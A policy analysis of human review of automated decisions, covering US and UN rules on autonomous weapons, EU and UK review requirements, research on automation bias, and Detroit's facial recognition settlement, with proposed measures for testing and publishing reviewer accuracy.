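The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. American diplomats have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the threat, and that judgment about where, when and why to use a weapon can be enough.

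US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before deployment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. Operator-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attack, such as Patriot and AEGIS, are exempt from the review. The directive still requires them to have displays that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching autonomous functions on and off.

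Software such as Maven falls largely outside this policy because it helps people choose targets, and a person then orders the strike. The general law of war still applies, including the duty to verify targets, which the UN mission invoked over the Minab strike. That law does not set a minimum time or number of reviewers, so investigators can usually judge whether the verification was adequate only after an attack.

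Over 50 countries have endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. It covers a wide range of software, including decision-support systems. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, and senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses. The declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states follow it.

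### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding document containing elements of a possible agreement. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding rules, and that the United States wanted flexibility on how people would exercise judgment.

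The document describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this wording could include sensors and analytical software in a wide network simply because they can contribute to an attack. If so, governments might have to review their legality as parts of a weapon. It is not clear that governments intended this.

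Sari's reading matters for targeting software because an army could say that its system is not autonomous if an officer approves every strike. A system that could attack without the officer would still count as autonomous if the definition depends on capability, but 20 seconds of approval might be enough to exclude it if the definition depends on actual use. States are likely to disagree over this again when they draft detailed rules.

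States negotiating rules on autonomous weapons have already weakened the provisions on human control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft of November 2024 would have prohibited using systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". A later draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), would bar states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. It also included duties on human judgement and control, but Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that it did not clearly prohibit systems that lack such judgement and control.

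The phrase "context-appropriate" does not specify when a person must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations whether a person could do so indirectly, before the system selects a target. If so, a commander might comply by limiting the area, duration and types of target, without anyone looking at the individual targets. In policing, this would resemble approving the watchlist and the threshold, then arresting people on the camera's matches without anyone checking them. Such limits can greatly reduce the number of mistakes, and there may be no time for anything else against incoming missiles. But they are not human review of the result and cannot catch an error in a particular case.

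In the final September text, states affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that they also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Without some of those properties, operators have little basis for deciding whether to trust a system, and investigators have little chance of working out what went wrong.

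The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. That could include a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but the conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

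The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. The Assembly's committees decide by majority vote, but under the convention a few determined opponents can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

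### Who reviews, and who checks the review

The table compares the rules that define a role for a reviewer or operator.

| Rule | Who must review | When | Power to overrule | Who checks that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority and competence, under the regulators' guidance | Before the decision, or afterwards on request where the law permits automation | Yes | Data protection authorities and courts |
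| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A person acting for the police or other authority | Before the decision, or afterwards where a law permits automation | Implied by the right to human intervention | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU passenger data directive | Staff of the national unit, then police | Before police act on a match | Yes; police must prefer the reviewer's result where relevant | The unit's data protection officer, the national regulator and courts |
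| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Trained people chosen by the user; two for a biometric match, unless a law exempts police or border use | During use; before action on a biometric match | Yes, including power to stop the system | National regulators, usually data protection authorities for police and border systems |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, police rules | Someone whose involvement is "meaningful" | Before the decision, on request afterwards, or on reconsideration if police withhold the safeguards | Implied by "meaningful" | The ICO and courts |
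| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained operators in federal civilian agencies | Suited to the use | Yes, through oversight and intervention | The agency itself, reporting to the White House budget office |
| Washington State law | Trained people with authority | Before decisions with legal effects | Yes | Courts, if someone challenges the decision |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | At an "appropriate" level, possibly before a target is known | Yes, where the design provides it | Senior Pentagon officials, before development and deployment |
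| Political Declaration | Trained military users and senior officials | Not specified | States should be able to deactivate systems | Nobody outside the state |
| UN experts' text, September 2026 | People exercising judgement and control | Not settled | Not settled | Nobody; the text is not binding |

European regulators can inspect civilian agencies' files without waiting for a complaint. In Washington State, courts usually examine a review only if someone challenges the result, and that person must first learn that police used facial recognition. Pentagon officials review and approve a weapon's design and the plans for its use before any operator has accepted or rejected a target.

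## Ways to make human review effective

Most laws on human review are based on the assumption that a trained person with the power to overrule software will do so when it is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. He argues that people cannot reliably do what is required of them, so the rules make faulty systems look safe and shift blame to junior staff.

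### The case against relying on reviewers

Green cites a study in which police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's advice, but typically to detain defendants it had recommended releasing. He thinks the job itself is the problem. An agency usually adopts software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes, which is harder than making the original decision.

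Rules that require human review can also do harm, because officials who would not trust an inaccurate system to act alone may approve it if a person will check the results. Green argues that if software needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system, such as a reviewer, can take the blame when it fails. This protects the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

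One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading, decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. News reports focused more on the operators' error than on the control room's design or the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

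Detroit's police leaders defended facial recognition software after two wrongful arrests. After the arrest of Robert Williams, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said that facial recognition had not failed. After Porcha Woodruff sued, his successor said the software had worked as designed, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The department blamed the photo line-up. The detectives made serious mistakes, but senior officials had chosen to use the software and decided how to supervise its use.

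### What imperfect review can still do

Green's evidence gives weaker support to the claim that human review achieves nothing. German staff discarded 59% of the passenger cases that software flagged in 2025, and airport screeners found most complete bombs even when their detectors missed many. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

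Much of his evidence also concerns predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A border officer, by contrast, can check a passport. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to reviewers who have no more information than the software.

The operator is not always the only one blamed. Robert Williams sued the city and the police chief as well as the detective, and Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). But that took a three-year lawsuit, and most people whom software wrongly flags will not sue.

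Green would keep the reviewers, but he wants an agency to show in writing, before it starts using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The developers would test how well people and the software work together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the work. The agency's case would need public review and approval. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff responded to the software.

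One way to state what an agency would have to prove is to divide the share of correct alerts that reviewers uphold by the share of wrong alerts they uphold. Call the result R:

odds that an upheld alert is correct = odds before review × R

If R is 1, review adds nothing. In the airport example, reviewers uphold 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, so R is 18. The odds rise from 9 in 10,000 to 162 in 10,000, which matches the 1.6% precision calculated earlier. Under the costs assumed there, an arrest requires odds of at least one to five, which means an R of at least about 222. An agency that wanted to arrest people based on its reviewers' judgement would have to prove that their R was about twelve times as high as in this example.

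Such tests would have the same limits as the screening experiments described earlier. Intelligence agencies would also object to public approval, though a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector could examine the results in private.

### Changing what reviewers see

Asking people to make a preliminary judgement before they see the software's answer gives them something to compare it with. Green reports experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, and considers it worth testing further. It does not remove automation bias. The West Point cadets answered first and still followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, and Rosbach's pathology experts gave up 38 of their own correct assessments. Neither study measured how much judging first helped, because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start.

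The method takes extra time, and it does not work when the reviewer sees only alerts, because the alert already reveals the software's answer. It suits cabin baggage screening better, because a screener could search the whole image before the red frame appears. This might reduce the harm from misplaced alarms that Huegli and colleagues found in 2025, although they did not test it. In a retrospective face search, the operator could write down the suspect's visible features before opening the list of candidates. This adaptation is plausible, but the experiments Green cites did not involve face searches.

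Hiding the similarity score would stop reviewers from counting the same evidence twice. This claim rests mostly on argument rather than data. But reviewers would also lose a warning that some matches are weak. An agency could avoid this by using the score to choose which alerts need a longer examination and revealing it only after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

A second reviewer helps most when they do not know the first reviewer's decision. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid train bombings after a computer search suggested his fingerprint as a possible match. Other examiners who knew the first examiner's conclusion confirmed it, and Mayfield spent two weeks in custody. The Justice Department's inspector general later criticised this method of verification.

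A second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision may still repeat the first reviewer's mistake. If two reviewers each had an R of 18 and made unrelated errors, their combined R would be 324, enough to justify an arrest in the airport example. But the false alerts that pass the first review tend to be the closest look-alikes. If the second reviewer upheld half of those and 90% of the true alerts, the second review would multiply the odds by only 1.8, and the combined R would be about 32.

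At five minutes each, a second review of the 508 alerts that the first reviewers upheld would add only about 42 hours to the first review's 834. A second reviewer who received only upheld alerts would know the earlier decision. Mixing in the same number of rejected alerts would conceal that decision but double the extra time to about 85 hours.

### Recording and testing decisions

In a 2026 experiment by Beck and colleagues, the most direct recent trial of a review screen, people who had to type a correction rejected fewer wrong figures. Yet some agencies deliberately make disagreement harder. Green notes that Allegheny County requires staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also discourages justified ones. An agency could make accepting and overriding equally easy by asking for one short reason in either case.

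An agency can measure its reviewers' accuracy by inserting test cases with known answers into their work. Airports already do this by adding images of bombs to X-ray scans. To test reviewers of face matches, police could use photographs of volunteers, pairing some with another picture of the same person and others with a picture of a look-alike. The look-alike pairs would show how often reviewers correctly reject a false match.

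Such a test needs a fair number of cases. If an operator rejects 95 of 100 look-alikes, her true rejection rate is probably between 89% and 98%. If she also upholds 90% of correct matches, R could be from about 8 to more than 50. Testing 100 pairs of each kind would take almost 17 hours at five minutes a pair, so a force might spread the test over a year. The force would have to remove the test cases before anyone acted on them, and make them hard to recognise, because operators who notice a test may take more care than usual. It should also keep the mix realistic, since frequent look-alikes could make operators too suspicious of real matches.

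Limiting the number of alerts each reviewer handles can prevent staff from accepting or dismissing alerts without examining them. At five minutes an alert, a reviewer who did nothing else could examine 96 in an eight-hour shift. A limit of 60 would allow time for breaks and difficult cases, but the airport would need about 167 shifts per million travellers instead of 104. The agency must also decide what happens to alerts above the limit, or they will accumulate in a backlog. The case for a limit is based mainly on this arithmetic, because the experiments on workload gave mixed results.

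Logging every override takes little extra work once the software records decisions automatically. Green recommends using the log to check whether staff treat racial groups differently. The log should also include accepted alerts and when the reviewer opened the evidence, because auditors cannot distinguish good judgement from habit by the override rate alone. It also has to be kept long enough to be available when errors come to light. Detroit keeps its facial recognition audit trail for at least one year, but some wrongful arrests in other cities took more than three years to become public.

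### Detroit's corroboration rule

Police departments commonly warn officers that a face match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest. According to the ACLU of Maryland, police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful-arrest cases. It says a major source of the problem is that police go straight from a match to a line-up.

Detroit's earlier policy banned arrests based only on a facial recognition match. The department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that it had also introduced three independent sign-offs after arresting Robert Williams. Neither measure prevented Woodruff's arrest in 2023, which rested on a line-up as well as a match.

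The settlement with Robert Williams specifies what else officers need. Its terms are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence independently connects the suspect with the crime. A facial recognition lead alone does not count.
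- Police may not arrest someone, or request a warrant, on the basis of a lead and a line-up identification alone. They need further independent and reliable evidence.
- Only a witness who saw the culprit in person may view the line-up. The officer who conducts it must not know which person is the suspect and must not mention facial recognition.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead. Two commanding officers must then approve any arrest or warrant request in writing.
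- Investigators must attach the lead report to a warrant request. The report describes any flaws or alterations in the searched image and states how many other pictures of the person are in the database.

The last item lets a judge see how police found the suspect. The number of other pictures can also matter, because a match to one old photograph is less convincing if the software failed to match several newer ones of the same man.

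These rules would have stopped the line-up in Robert Williams's case, because the shop employee who picked him had seen only a recording of the theft. They would also have helped Kylese Perryman, who spent five days in jail after police in Minnesota arrested him in 2021. CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology* reports his claims that investigators held no line-up, ignored alibis they could have checked and overlooked his tattoos, which the suspect did not have.

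Detroit's supervisors still have to judge what counts as independent. The form they sign lists DNA, fingerprints and phone records, but also "witness statements" and three blank lines for other evidence. The line-up rules advise against fillers who look too much like the suspect, so an innocent look-alike may still stand out. The main protection is therefore the evidence officers must find before the line-up. The phone evidence in the earlier example has an R of 900 (90% divided by 0.1%).

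The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the new policies the best in the nation, though the ACLU represented Robert Williams and helped negotiate them. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the police may not propose weakening these protections.

Police have used the software much less since the settlement. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead, whereas about 60% of the 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news organisation. The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules, but they may not be the only cause, because the department was already revising its line-up procedure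 after Woodruff sued in 2023.

It is too early to tell whether the rules prevent wrongful arrests. In 2023, 100 searches led to one known wrongful arrest. At that rate, there was about a 69% chance that the 37 searches over the next two years would lead to none, even under the old rules. Running fewer searches also reduces the number of false matches, regardless of the quality of the review.

It is also unknown whether more crimes have gone unsolved as a result. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how many arrests or convictions resulted from facial recognition. The settlement required it to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between 2017 and August 2023, and to identify those without independent evidence. By spring 2026 the department had finished the audit but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. The audit could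 show how often detectives relied on a match and a line-up alone, including in cases that never led to a lawsuit.

### Training and explanations

Training can correct ignorance of the rules more easily than it can correct automation bias. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system. Practice with feedback on each answer may help more, as it seemed to help the newly trained airport screeners. But few police officers learn which of the matches they rejected were correct.

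Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and their account of Tesla gives an example of relying on warnings instead. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars and gave them a software update with more prominent warnings to drivers. The update came with a written summary that drivers could ignore, but no training or test. Four months later the federal road safety agency opened an investigation into the update.

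The length of a training course is weak evidence of whether it works. In April 2025 a member of Detroit's police board asked how long the department's examiners train to identify faces. The answer was three days, according to live notes by a citizen reporter, Ziyad (2025). Testing examiners on unfamiliar faces after the course would be more informative.

In the experiments Green reviews, explanations of how the software reached its answer did not improve people's use of algorithmic predictions, though several laws call for such explanations. They sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Showing people the model's workings also made them worse at noticing its errors. A list of facts to check is more promising, because it directs the reviewer to evidence outside the software. Detroit's lead report partly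 does this by describing the flaws in the image.

### When review is the wrong remedy

Some decisions come too quickly or in numbers too large for anyone to examine. Commanders defending against incoming missiles have to rely on testing the weapon and setting its limits beforehand. If there is time to wait, it is better to slow the process or reduce the number of cases. Detroit's facial recognition rules reduce the number by prohibiting searches of live and recorded video and limiting searches of still images to violent crimes and serious home invasions.

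A high share of wrong results does not prove that a system is too inaccurate to use. Green cites Detroit's police chief admitting that the city's software was wrong 96% of the time. A list of 25 candidates that includes the right person is also 96% wrong, but it may still be useful to someone who can pick him out. A system is too inaccurate for a given purpose when neither reviewers nor further enquiries can make a correct result likely enough to justify the action. Green would also ban some uses, including police facial recognition, regardless of accuracy, because he considers them unjust in themselves.

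Where reviewers make results worse, the agency should consider letting the software's alert trigger the next step directly. The clearest example is Hügli and colleagues' advice to search every bag that sets off an explosives alarm. Green also accepts automation for decisions that follow fixed rules and need little discretion, if the software has passed rigorous and transparent tests.

The choice between human review and automatic action depends on how much the next step harms an innocent person. In the airport example, reviewers spare about 9,500 harmless travellers and wrongly clear an average of 0.9 real threats. If a missed threat does 10,000 units of harm, those wrong clearances do 9,000. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages, review is then worthwhile if it spares each harmless traveller more than about 0.95 units of harm. Automatic action would be better for a quick swab that does half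 a unit of harm, and much worse for a search that does 50.

An automatic swab would also happen before anyone decided whether to detain the passenger, whereas an automatic arrest would do the serious harm before a person had reviewed the case. The passenger could still hold someone responsible for an automated decision, as long as a named official had approved the threshold and the agency had to pay for mistakes.

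### What agencies should publish

Arrest totals do not show how much reviewers contribute, but the following measures would:

| Measure | What to publish | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | The number, as a share of everything screened, and the threshold | The software's burden on the public and on staff |
| Overrides | The share of alerts that reviewers reject, by reason and demographic group | Whether reviewers change the outcome, and for whom |
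| Confirmed errors | Wrong alerts as a share of all alerts, and the stops, searches and arrests that followed | How many mistakes got past review, and what harm they did |
| Time per review | The median, and the share of reviews that took only a few seconds | Whether staff had a chance to examine the evidence |
| Audited misses | The share of planted threats or volunteers missed by the software, and the share wrongly rejected by reviewers | False negatives that routine records do not show |

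Eurasia Review similarly proposes that police report wrong alerts both as a share of scans and as a share of alerts. To measure misses, auditors need to plant test cases, because random checks rarely find a real threat, even among rejected alerts. A random sample of 1,000 of the airport's 9,500 rejected alerts would have less than a 10% chance of including one.

Publishing some of these figures could help an attacker. An airport should not announce which bombs its detectors miss, but it can give the results to an independent inspector and publish the inspector's conclusion. Police have less reason to keep secret how long their operators spend reviewing a match.

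The Detroit Police Department already publishes more than most departments. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists the year's searches by type of crime, outcome, image source, and the race and sex of the person pictured. It records no searches that broke the policy in 2025 up to 28 December, and the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) records none in the first six weeks of 2026. Neither report counts arrests, mistaken leads or candidates whom examiners rejected. The department ran nine searches in a year, so it could publish the outcome of each one after removing anything that would identify the people involved.
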